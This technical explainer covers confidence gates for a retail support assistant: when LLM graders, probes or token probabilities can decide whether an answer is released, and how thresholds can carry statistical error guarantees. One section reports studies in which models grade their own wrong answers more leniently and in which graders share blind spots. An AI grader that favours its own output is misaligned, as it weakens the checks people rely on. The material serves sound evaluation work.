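With a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, the system sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench to GPT-6 and let Jev judge the rest. It was right on 93.4% of all the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It beat GPT-6 because Jev was confidently right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, with stricter thresholds, Jev alone scored 76.1%, while GPT-6 alone and the combined system both scored 90.2%. The combined system sent 74% of those pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

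Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. In those cases, 7.9% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. This is a concern for a support assistant, whose wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

### Grading with nothing to check against

The most discouraging result in the same study came from 200 general responses, half of which people had marked as containing invented material. Li and colleagues asked three graders to identify those responses without a source or reference answer. Jev agreed with the human labels on 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence predicted its own errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold could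 have improved the result. On 400 summaries that came with the original document, the three graders agreed with about 69% of the labels.

This is one small sample, and GPT-6 was not among the graders. Some of the labels may also be wrong. On short answers from the same benchmark, a human check found that the evidence did not support the labels in 24 of the 26 cases that both Jev and GPT-6 had supposedly missed. Still, the direction of the result agrees with evidence cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) that graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

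GPT-6 scored 93.1% on JudgeBench, which shows that a grader can do well on some questions without sources. It could work out many of the answers by reasoning, and it only had to choose between two candidates, one of which was always correct. A gate usually has to judge a single answer, which often states facts that can't be worked out by reasoning.

### Mistakes that both models make

A grader that relies on its own knowledge can't correct a false belief that it shares with the assistant. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A grader that misses 20% of them lets 20 through, or 2% of all answers. If the grader misses 60% because both models learned the same misconceptions, 60 get through, or 6%.

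Adding a second grader helps only if it catches wrong answers that the first one misses. If two graders each miss 20% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent, 4 of every 100 wrong answers would get past both. If the second grader tends to miss the same answers as the first, nearly all of the 20 that get past the first would get past the second too.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. A second comparison, of 349 models, found 42% against an expected 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may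 explain some of this agreement, but are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Among the 71 models, having the same provider mattered less than accuracy did, so using a grader from another company removes only some of the shared errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a second grader catches the first one's errors. They gave three low-priced general models 84 of the most confident errors that Jev, a decision model, had made in rating essays, dialogues and other texts. Those models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 94.8%. The rate was 86.5% for confident errors by Perplexity's Decider, another decision model. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a low-priced model never improved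 on the best single grader by more than 2.7 points.

Many of these "errors" are matters of opinion, however. In 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated, the raters disagreed with one another. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. But when Jev gave a probability of 1, consulting GPT-6 made almost no difference. The two were both right or both wrong in all but two of 2,332 such cases across Li and colleagues' three main benchmarks. A stronger grader can correct errors when the first grader is unsure, but a routine that consults it only then will miss the errors the first grader is certain about.

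### Do models go easy on their own answers?

When a model grades its own answers, the grader and the answerer share all their knowledge, and several studies have measured how much less reliable this makes the grades. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every grader was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself, even after the analysis adjusted for how readily each grader approves answers and how hard each model's errors are to spot.

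Similarity between the answering and grading models has the same effect, but milder. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models from four families as answerers and graders. The more alike two models' outputs were, the more often the grader accepted wrong answers, whether or not the models came from the same family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a grader from another family.

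A model's preference for its own answers is justified if those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified preference from bias by using questions with known answers. Stronger models produced fewer wrong answers, so their preference was justified more often. But on the questions they got wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did. Letting the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

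Not every model is worse at catching its own mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 caught a larger share of its own mistakes than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini caught the smallest share in its own work. A model that gives its answer a low grade may still be unable to fix it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models become less accurate when they revise their answers without outside feedback, so a gate should withhold or defer a low-scoring answer instead of releasing a rewrite.

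The miss rate depends on the pairing of assistant and grader, so a figure from a public benchmark is a poor guide to any particular pair. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error estimates for each pair against known answers. The retailer can do this by collecting wrong answers from its own assistant and counting how many the grader passes. About 100 wrong answers are enough to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 60%.

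## Which score lets the most answers through at a fixed accuracy?

An operator who wants 95% of released answers to be right needs the score that meets this target while holding back the fewest answers. In November 2026, Alves and Vermeersch had one small model answer 10,705 test questions, scored the answers in eight ways and recorded how many each score let through at a given accuracy.

### The eight scores

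The model was Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion parameters. More than 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model reads a passage and copies out the words that answer a question. The rest were multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A program marked a SQuAD answer right if it contained or closely matched a reference answer, and a TruthfulQA answer right if it picked a correct option. The program marked 81% of all the answers right.

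The first score came from a probe. At every token, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of 2,304 numbers from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. The probe reads this list at the final token of the answer, the only position that can draw on the whole passage, question and answer. It rescales the numbers to a common range (z), multiplies each by a learned weight (w), adds them up with a constant (b), and turns the total into a probability:

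$$s=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b).$$

Alves and Vermeersch fitted the weights on about 75,000 labelled answers, which took under two minutes once they had the hidden states. They left Gemma's own weights unchanged.

Three more scores came from classifiers that use only text, so they also work with closed models. An embedding model turns the passage, question and answer into lists of numbers, and each classifier learns from the same labels which combinations go with right answers. The classifiers were a logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost.

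The last four scores needed no training on labelled answers. They were the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the output of Laya, an open-weight decision model, a grade from Gemma in a second call, and a confidence figure that Gemma wrote with its answer.

### Coverage at 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
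| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text-only, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text-only, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Decision model (Laya) | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Self-grading | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
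| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a 95% accuracy target, the probe would release 621 of every 1,000 answers, token log-probability 154, self-grading 5 and stated confidence none. The gap is much smaller at 90%, where five scores release more than 70% of answers. At 95%, every method except the probe had too many mistakes among its highest-scoring answers. Laya is the clearest example, with coverage falling from 57.3% at the 90% target to 0.2% at 95%.

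Self-grading failed for a second reason, which is that Gemma used only 13 different grades for all 10,705 answers. The most reliable grades covered 0.5% of answers, and the next threshold down let through so many mistakes that accuracy fell below 90%. Stated confidence took only eight values, and no threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy.

Alves and Vermeersch computed the token score by averaging over the short answer alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. When they averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting and an explanatory sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

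Each threshold was chosen on the same answers used to measure coverage, which can overstate a score's coverage. This made almost no difference for the probe. When its threshold was set on nine tenths of the answers and tested on the remaining tenth, its average coverage at 95% accuracy was 61.9%.

### Why the lowest calibration error belonged to the worst scores

Anyone choosing by ECE would have picked self-grading (0.07) over the probe (0.22). Most scores from self-grading and stated confidence were close to the overall accuracy, like those of the flat scorer described earlier. This gives a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. The resolution term of the Brier score was 0.029 for self-grading and 0.064 for the probe.

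The probe's scores were too low, partly because of a deliberate choice in training. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one in the training data, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each right answer a third of the weight of a wrong one. A probe that fits data weighted this way perfectly gives each answer a third of its true odds of being right. For example, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The weighting lowers every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't change the ranking, and Platt scaling can undo it.

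After Platt scaling, all eight scores had an ECE of 0.02 or less, so the remaining difference between them was how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's Brier score was then 0.09, compared with 0.10 for token log-probability and the text-only classifiers, 0.13 for Laya and self-grading, and 0.15 for stated confidence.

### Limits of the test

The 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers also graded them. Its 0.5% coverage shows how badly a very small model grades itself, but doesn't indicate how well a strong separate grader such as GPT-6 would do.

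The comparison also favoured the probe and the text-only classifiers, which were trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers to the same kind of question. The other four scores had no such training, and Laya might have done better with it. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement between sampled answers because it requires generating several answers to each question, so the test doesn't show how that score compares.

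This result is mainly about one reading task, because TruthfulQA supplied only 164 of the test answers. On those, self-grading had an AUROC of 0.66 and the probe 0.62, but the margins of error overlap so much that either could be better. The researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and have not released their code.

### What happens on new kinds of question

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the same scores, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. The subjects included biomedicine, film plots and school textbooks, but every question still came with a passage to read. Gemma got 65% of the questions right.

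The probe still ranked answers better than any other score on all six datasets, and its AUROC over all the answers fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. But its coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, and no other score's coverage was above 0.4%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the new answers themselves.

A team that kept its old threshold of 0.5 would have seen the accuracy of the probe's released answers fall from 95% to 88%. A gate can lose this much accuracy even if its score works as well as before. On the original data, that threshold released 76.1% of right answers and 17.9% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers at each level of base accuracy (the model's accuracy before any gate).

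| Base accuracy | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 616 of 810 | 34 of 190 | 94.8% |
| 65% | 495 of 650 | 63 of 350 | 88.8% |

In odds, the formula given earlier for grounding checks becomes simpler. If a is the base accuracy, r the share of right answers the gate releases and w the share of wrong answers it releases, then

$$\text{odds that a released answer is right}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{r}{w}.$$

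A 95% accuracy target allows one wrong answer for every 19 right ones released. At a base accuracy of 81%, the gate must release a share of the right answers about 4.5 times as large as the share of wrong answers it releases. At 65%, the share must be more than 10 times as large, which requires a much stricter threshold.

Alves and Vermeersch did not separate the effects of lower base accuracy and weaker ranking on coverage, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At the 97% target on the original data, the probe released about 46% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. With a base accuracy of 65%, those pass rates would give 32% coverage and an accuracy of only 93%. A 95% target would therefore have left coverage below 32% even if the probe had ranked answers as well as before, so lower base accuracy explains most of the fall in coverage from 62.1%.

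The results also vary widely between datasets, which the overall figures don't show. The threshold of 0.5 released 94% of the right answers in one dataset and 21% in the one drawn from school textbooks. If a retailer adds a new product range, the assistant may get more of the new questions wrong, so more errors pass the gate, or its scores may be lower on the unfamiliar text, so staff receive a queue of mostly correct answers.

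### Do trained scores transfer worse than token probabilities?

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared mean log-probability with a trained router, a program that decides whether a small model can handle a question or should pass it to a stronger one. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the router learned from 1,000 labelled exam questions per model. On new questions from the same exam benchmark, the router's average AUROC was 0.662, close to the 0.681 for log-probability. On TriviaQA, the router's AUROC fell to 0.546, barely better than guessing, while log-probability's rose to 0.782.

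This result may differ from the probe's success on new datasets because the router uses only the question. It can learn which topics a model often gets wrong, but what it learns may not apply to another set of questions. It also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The scores that Alves and Vermeersch trained all use the answer too. On their six new datasets, the text-only classifiers and token log-probability both averaged an AUROC of 0.73, down from 0.80, so training did not make the classifiers transfer any worse.

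Nguyen also found that averaging several scores can work less well than using one alone. For one model, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.714, while the average of all the scores had 0.523. A regression that learns a weight for each score, like the one Phillips and colleagues used to combine entropy with a probe, reduces this risk but needs labelled answers.

### Do hidden states hold more than the model's output shows?

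The probe's large lead suggests that hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the output. Other studies support this less strongly than the 62.1% figure does.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 science questions. They scored other answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. But log-probability was a weak baseline, because choosing the option with the highest log-probability gave the right answer to only 41% of the same four-option questions. The hidden-state scores of right and wrong answers also overlapped substantially, and Armstrong and colleagues write that the method "is not a reliable stand-alone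 detector".

Several other 2026 papers found small gains or none from using hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which tested models that write code, the probe was slightly behind log-probability on one model (0.677 against 0.703) and level with token entropy on another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a probe had the best Brier score after Platt scaling, but scores computed from the output generally had a lower ECE.

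A probe may also be detecting something other models can detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states models produce while reading a question. In the standard evaluation, probes on a model's own states predicted its correctness no better than probes on a different model's states. Part of the signal is therefore probably how hard the question is.

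The size of the training set may explain some of the disagreement. Alves and Vermeersch had about 75,000 labelled answers in one format, and all six of their new datasets used that format. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025) that probes detect errors well but carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Format also matters. When Armstrong and colleagues used their science-question score to pick the best of five free-form trivia answers, accuracy was 35.3%, below the 36.0% from taking the model's first choice. Perfect picks would have reached 46.7%.

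Probes don't reliably catch confident mistakes either. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. A false answer built from familiar associations can therefore look like a true one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that its probe missed wrong answers that the model gave consistently. For the retailer, "30 days" learned from other shops is this kind of mistake.

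The most relevant evidence for a support assistant comes from *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025). They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B in a financial company's customer-support system, where the model answered from internal documents. They report that the classifier outperformed strong baselines and that activations from a single middle layer were enough. That supports trying such a probe when a team has an open-weight model and plenty of labelled answers.

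### Is stated confidence always the worst?

Larger models do better than Gemma at stating their confidence. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes/no tasks and found that stated confidence often ranked cases well but was coarse. Each of the 25 pairings of model and dataset had between 1 and 13 usable thresholds. On one task GPT-4o-mini's confidence took only two values, so an operator could accept either every answer or one fixed share of them.

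Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the results with a regression raised the number of score levels from 2 to 228, but this method needs ten calls and can make the ranking worse. With GPT-4.1-mini on one dataset, a measure of how well the score separated the two classes fell from 0.976 to 0.772.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked individual claims in long texts by gpt-oss-120b better than token log-probabilities did. This is the reverse of the order in Alves and Vermeersch's table. The log-probability scores left more errors among the most confident claims, which are the ones a strict gate releases. The model was about 60 times the size of Gemma 2 2B and the task was different, so both results can be correct.

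The ranking of methods changes even among small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation ranked first, with an AUROC of 0.688, while scores from a separate grading prompt rated correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) reports the largest reversal. It compares four methods on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, using 200 trivia questions for each. Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.691, and first on Qwen, with 0.892. The correlation between the two models' rankings of the methods was −0.80.

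That figure is much less reliable than it looks, because only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's were labelled correct, so each AUROC depends on very few correct answers. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.499 to 0.859, and the intervals for the four methods overlap on both models, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The accuracies of 6% and 2.5% are also suspiciously low, since Nguyen's somewhat larger models got 55% to 72% on questions from the same benchmark. The marking rules may have counted many correct answers as wrong.

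### How faulty labels change the winner

Every comparison depends on labels that mark which answers were right, and a program or another model usually assigns them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of labelling error.

Errors that have nothing to do with the score pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a share α of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share β of those labelled wrong are really right. If the errors are random, then

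$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

With both shares at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.88 appears as 0.80. Every score's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best score still ranks first, apart from noise.

The other kind of error does change the order. A common way to label answers is to count the words they share with a reference answer, which tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct. The product of token probabilities also falls as answers get longer. Because the score and the labels both penalise long answers, the score looks better than it is. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, answer length alone looked competitive as a confidence score under such labels, but it came last when a language model labelled the answers. Of the labelling methods they compared, the model-based ones agreed best with human judgments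 of 450 answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that a confidence score's AUROC can depend heavily on how answers are labelled as correct or incorrect. With word-overlap labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 on one model's answers to search questions, and semantic entropy had 0.836. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same answers, with the scores unchanged, perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy's to 0.729. For a second model, changing the labels made much less difference to either AUROC.

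Labelling errors also distort coverage at a fixed accuracy. If the labels mark a random 5% of right answers as wrong, even a gate that releases only right answers will appear to be 95% accurate, and a 97% target will look impossible. Labelling wrong answers as right does more harm, because a gate that releases too many wrong answers can then appear to meet its target.

Alves and Vermeersch's data show how sensitive the figures are to the way answers are marked. Their SQuAD test questions averaged 1.7 different reference answers each. When the researchers marked against only one reference, Gemma's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. The training questions had only one reference each, so the probe had learned to assign low confidence to some answers that the test counted as right. Marking both sets the same way roughly halved the probe's squared calibration error.

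Comparing a model's labelled accuracy with published results can catch the worst labelling errors. On TruthfulQA, Mittal and Mittal's labels put both models' accuracy near 60%, although published results for models of that size are below 30%. Under those labels, all four methods looked close to useless, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.59.

### When the benchmark gives the answer away

A method can score well on some datasets without measuring confidence. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Four of the datasets put both a correct and an invented answer into the model's prompt. On one of those four, a baseline that only compared the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98, so a high score on that dataset is no evidence that a method measures the model's uncertainty.

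The other two datasets had no answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, which mixes questions from several fields, two trained probes reached about 0.91 on the main model, while methods that need no labels were near chance. This agrees with Alves and Vermeersch's finding in favour of probes. On RAGTruth, every method, including the probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Răduță and colleagues' graders reached about 0.85 on a larger set of RAGTruth responses. For answers drawn from documents, a grader that reads the source therefore looks like a better choice than a probe.

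Studies also use one name for different scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that some papers on "token probability" score the answer, others the whole chain of reasoning, and others the word "True" in a second prompt. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the choice of tokens moved one score from 0.80 to 0.64, so two papers' results for token probability can differ because they measured different things.

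### What a team should measure on its own answers

The retailer can find out which score works best for its assistant by collecting drafts that the assistant wrote for real customers and having staff mark each one right or wrong. It can't learn this from published rankings. Two people should mark part of the sample separately. If they disagree on 5% of answers, the labels are too noisy to test a 97% target.

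The team should then compute every candidate score on the same drafts and compare their coverage at the required accuracy. The candidates should include answer length, which needs no extra computation, and a classifier that sees only the question. If a probe or grader can't beat those two, it has probably learned which questions are hard but little about whether the answers are right. The team should also count how many different values each score takes.

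Small differences in coverage mean little in a small sample. If a gate releases 200 answers and 10 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 9%.

The team should record what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers the gate releases with the chosen score, separately for each type of question. With those two rates and the odds formula, it can work out how accurate the released answers would be if the assistant became less accurate. Suppose the gate releases 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 90% of drafts about deliveries are right, 98% of the released ones will be right. If only 60% of drafts about outside sellers are right, 91% of the released ones will be right.

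The formula assumes that the pass rates stay the same on new questions, so the team should test that too. It can leave one topic, such as outside sellers, out of the training and threshold-setting data, then measure both rates on that topic. After launch, staff should keep checking a random sample of released answers, because the review queue contains only the answers the gate stopped.

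## How is the threshold chosen, and can an error rate be guaranteed?

An operator can set a gate's threshold by weighing the harm from mistakes or by limiting the share of released answers that may be wrong. The first method requires scores that work as probabilities. The second requires only a score that ranks answers well and some labelled examples, and a statistical test can then guarantee that the limit holds.

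### Working out the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer C, passing a case to staff costs D, and a right answer costs nothing. If a draft has a chance p of being right, releasing it costs (1 − p)C on average. That is less than D when

$$p>1-\frac{D}{C}.$$

With C = 100 and D = 5, the threshold is 0.95.

This assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they get a share e of the deferred cases wrong, deferral costs D + eC, and the threshold becomes

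$$p>1-\frac{D}{C}-e.$$

With e = 0.05, it falls to 0.90. The less reliable the reviewers are, the more the gate should release.

The cost rule fails if p is a raw score that only looks like a probability. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 pick the better of two texts and counted a pick as right if it matched people's preference. For summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement by accepting every pick with a confidence of at least 0.9. This met the target in only 42.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On chatbot replies, a threshold of 0.85 met an 85% target 0.1% of the time. A team that wants to use the rule should first correct its scores, for example with Platt scaling.

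An error limit can lead to a different gate because it applies to the released answers as a group. Suppose 600 drafts are each 99% likely to be right and another 100 are each 71% likely. Releasing all 700 produces about 35 errors, which a 5% limit just allows. But the 100 weaker drafts account for 29 of those errors, at a cost of 2,900. Deferring those drafts to staff who err 5% of the time would cost 1,000. An error limit makes most sense when nobody can put a price on a wrong answer, or when a contract specifies the limit.

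### When to abstain and when to defer

Abstaining also has a cost, A, because the customer leaves without an answer. If each cost were the same for every case, the system would only need whichever of abstaining and deferring had the lower cost. But questions that are hard for the model are often hard for staff too, so deferral is worth less when the score is low.

Suppose a person's chance of getting a case wrong is half the model's. Deferring then costs D + C(1 − p)/2. With C = 100, D = 5 and A = 30, releasing costs less than deferring when p is above 0.90, and deferring costs less than abstaining when p is above 0.50. The system therefore needs two thresholds. It releases drafts when p is above 0.90, sends them to staff when p is between 0.50 and 0.90, and abstains when p is below 0.50.

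A grader can use two thresholds in a similar way. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the statistics library MAPIE, the score is the probability that an answer contains invented material. The grader passes answers that score below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and leaves the rest undecided.

### Why the best threshold on a calibration set looks too good

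To apply an error limit, a team scores a calibration set of labelled answers held back for this purpose, then picks the loosest threshold at which the released answers meet the limit. This favours thresholds that happened to do well on that set, so the error rate on new answers may exceed the limit.

Suppose a threshold lets through 200 calibration answers and its true error rate is 6%. It will still show 10 errors or fewer, and so appear to meet a 5% limit, 34% of the time. Trying more thresholds gives luck more chances. If each of n unsuitable thresholds has a chance q of passing, and each has its own separate sample, the chance that at least one passes is

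$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With five thresholds like the one above, the figure is 88%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses this formula to show why uncorrected testing is unreliable. Thresholds tested on one calibration set share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but uncorrected testing is still unreliable.

Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4 thresholds chosen from the raw error rate on 500 calibration examples. The thresholds met the target in 47.5% of splits on summaries and 54.4% on chatbot replies, so an operator who works this way has roughly even odds of missing it.

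### Putting an upper limit on the true error rate

The remedy is to ask how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors observed. Suppose a threshold lets through n calibration answers and k of them are wrong. For any possible true rate R, the binomial distribution gives the chance of seeing k errors or fewer. The upper bound is the highest R at which that chance is still at least δ, a small probability that the operator chooses:

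$$\hat R^{+}=\max\{R:\,P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}.$$

*COIN* (2025) used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, to decide when a language model should answer. A threshold passes if the bound on its error rate is no higher than the error limit α.

The simplest case is a calibration set with no errors among the released answers. If the true error rate were R, the chance of n right answers in a row would be $(1-R)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, that chance must be at most 0.05 when R is 0.05. Since $0.95^{59}$ is 0.0485, 59 error-free answers are enough. A 1% limit at the same confidence takes 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is 0.0495.

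A sample of 59 is a bad plan, though, because a single error makes the gate fail. The table shows how many released answers a team needs to allow for some errors, and how often a gate with a true error rate of 3% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Released answers needed for a 5% limit | Observed error rate at that point | Chance that a gate with 3% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 17% |
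| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 23% |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% | 32% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% | 57% |

These are counts of released answers. If the gate releases 40% of drafts, 336 released answers require 840 labelled drafts.

### Testing more than one threshold

The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. To search among K thresholds, the team can test each one at δ/K instead of δ (the Bonferroni correction). The chance that any unsuitable threshold passes is then at most δ. With 20 thresholds, the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% limit rises from 59 to 117.

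Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. Before looking at the calibration results, the team lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a threshold that is too loose only if the first unsuitable one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. According to *Learn then Test* (2021), any order fixed in advance keeps the guarantee, but a badly chosen order yields fewer usable thresholds. For example, if the first threshold releases only 30 calibration answers, testing stops immediately, because even 30 correct answers out of 30 can't support a 5% limit on the error rate.

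A third option is to split the labelled data, choose a threshold freely on one part, and test that single threshold on the other.

All three guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either the procedure finds no usable threshold or the true error rate among released answers is at most α. This probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, so a value of 95% does not mean that each answer has a 95% chance of being right.

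### Two methods from 2024

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, made a different promise. Their system scores each answer by how many other sampled answers agree with it. If k of n calibration questions get a wrong answer that the gate releases, the threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the gate releases a wrong answer to the next question. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the gate may release up to 49 wrong answers. The method needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because raising the threshold can never increase k, the number of wrong answers released.

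However, n counts every question, including those the system declines. A gate that releases 100 answers to 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong has an error rate of 5% on this measure, although half of what customers see is wrong. The basic promise also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can do worse. (The paper gives versions with a stronger promise.)

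Jung and colleagues limited the error rate among accepted decisions, the rate that matters for a gate. They combined the Clopper–Pearson bound with fixed-sequence testing and applied the method to a chain of graders. Mistral 7B judged first, and uncertain cases went to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. Each model had its own threshold. To measure confidence, they used "simulated annotators", in which the grader judged each case five times, each time with five example preferences from a different person or sample. The confidence score was the average probability the grader gave to the winning label.

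With δ at 0.1, the guarantee should hold in at least 90% of splits. It held in 90.8% on summaries, where the chain decided 55.7% of cases, and in 91.0% on chatbot replies, where it decided 63.2%. GPT-4 alone, with thresholds chosen from the raw error rate, decided 57.7% and 60.9%. The guarantee therefore did not reduce coverage much here, although the comparison is not exact because the chain used three models.

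### Applying a guarantee to any score

Several methods from 2026 build on this work. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a procedure that takes any confidence score and looks for the loosest threshold whose upper bound meets the limit. Dong and Shinnou tested it with semantic entropy on seven open-weight models. The table gives average results on TriviaQA over 100 random splits, with coverage averaged only over the splits where CIC found a threshold.

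| Model | Error rate without a gate | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits with no usable threshold at 5% | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 0 | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 0 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% |
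| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |

The choice of bound mattered a great deal. Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. It is easier to compute, but it needs 600 error-free answers to support a 5% limit at 95% confidence, about ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% limit, six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any split.

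In the one split where Vicuna 7B got a threshold, its error rate on new questions was 5.7%. On a multiple-choice test, Vicuna 13B got a threshold in 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%. These results don't violate the guarantee, because a split with no threshold counts as meeting it. When a limit is barely within reach, the calibration sets that produce a threshold are mostly those that happen to make the error rate look lower than it is. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one produces a threshold therefore loses the guarantee.

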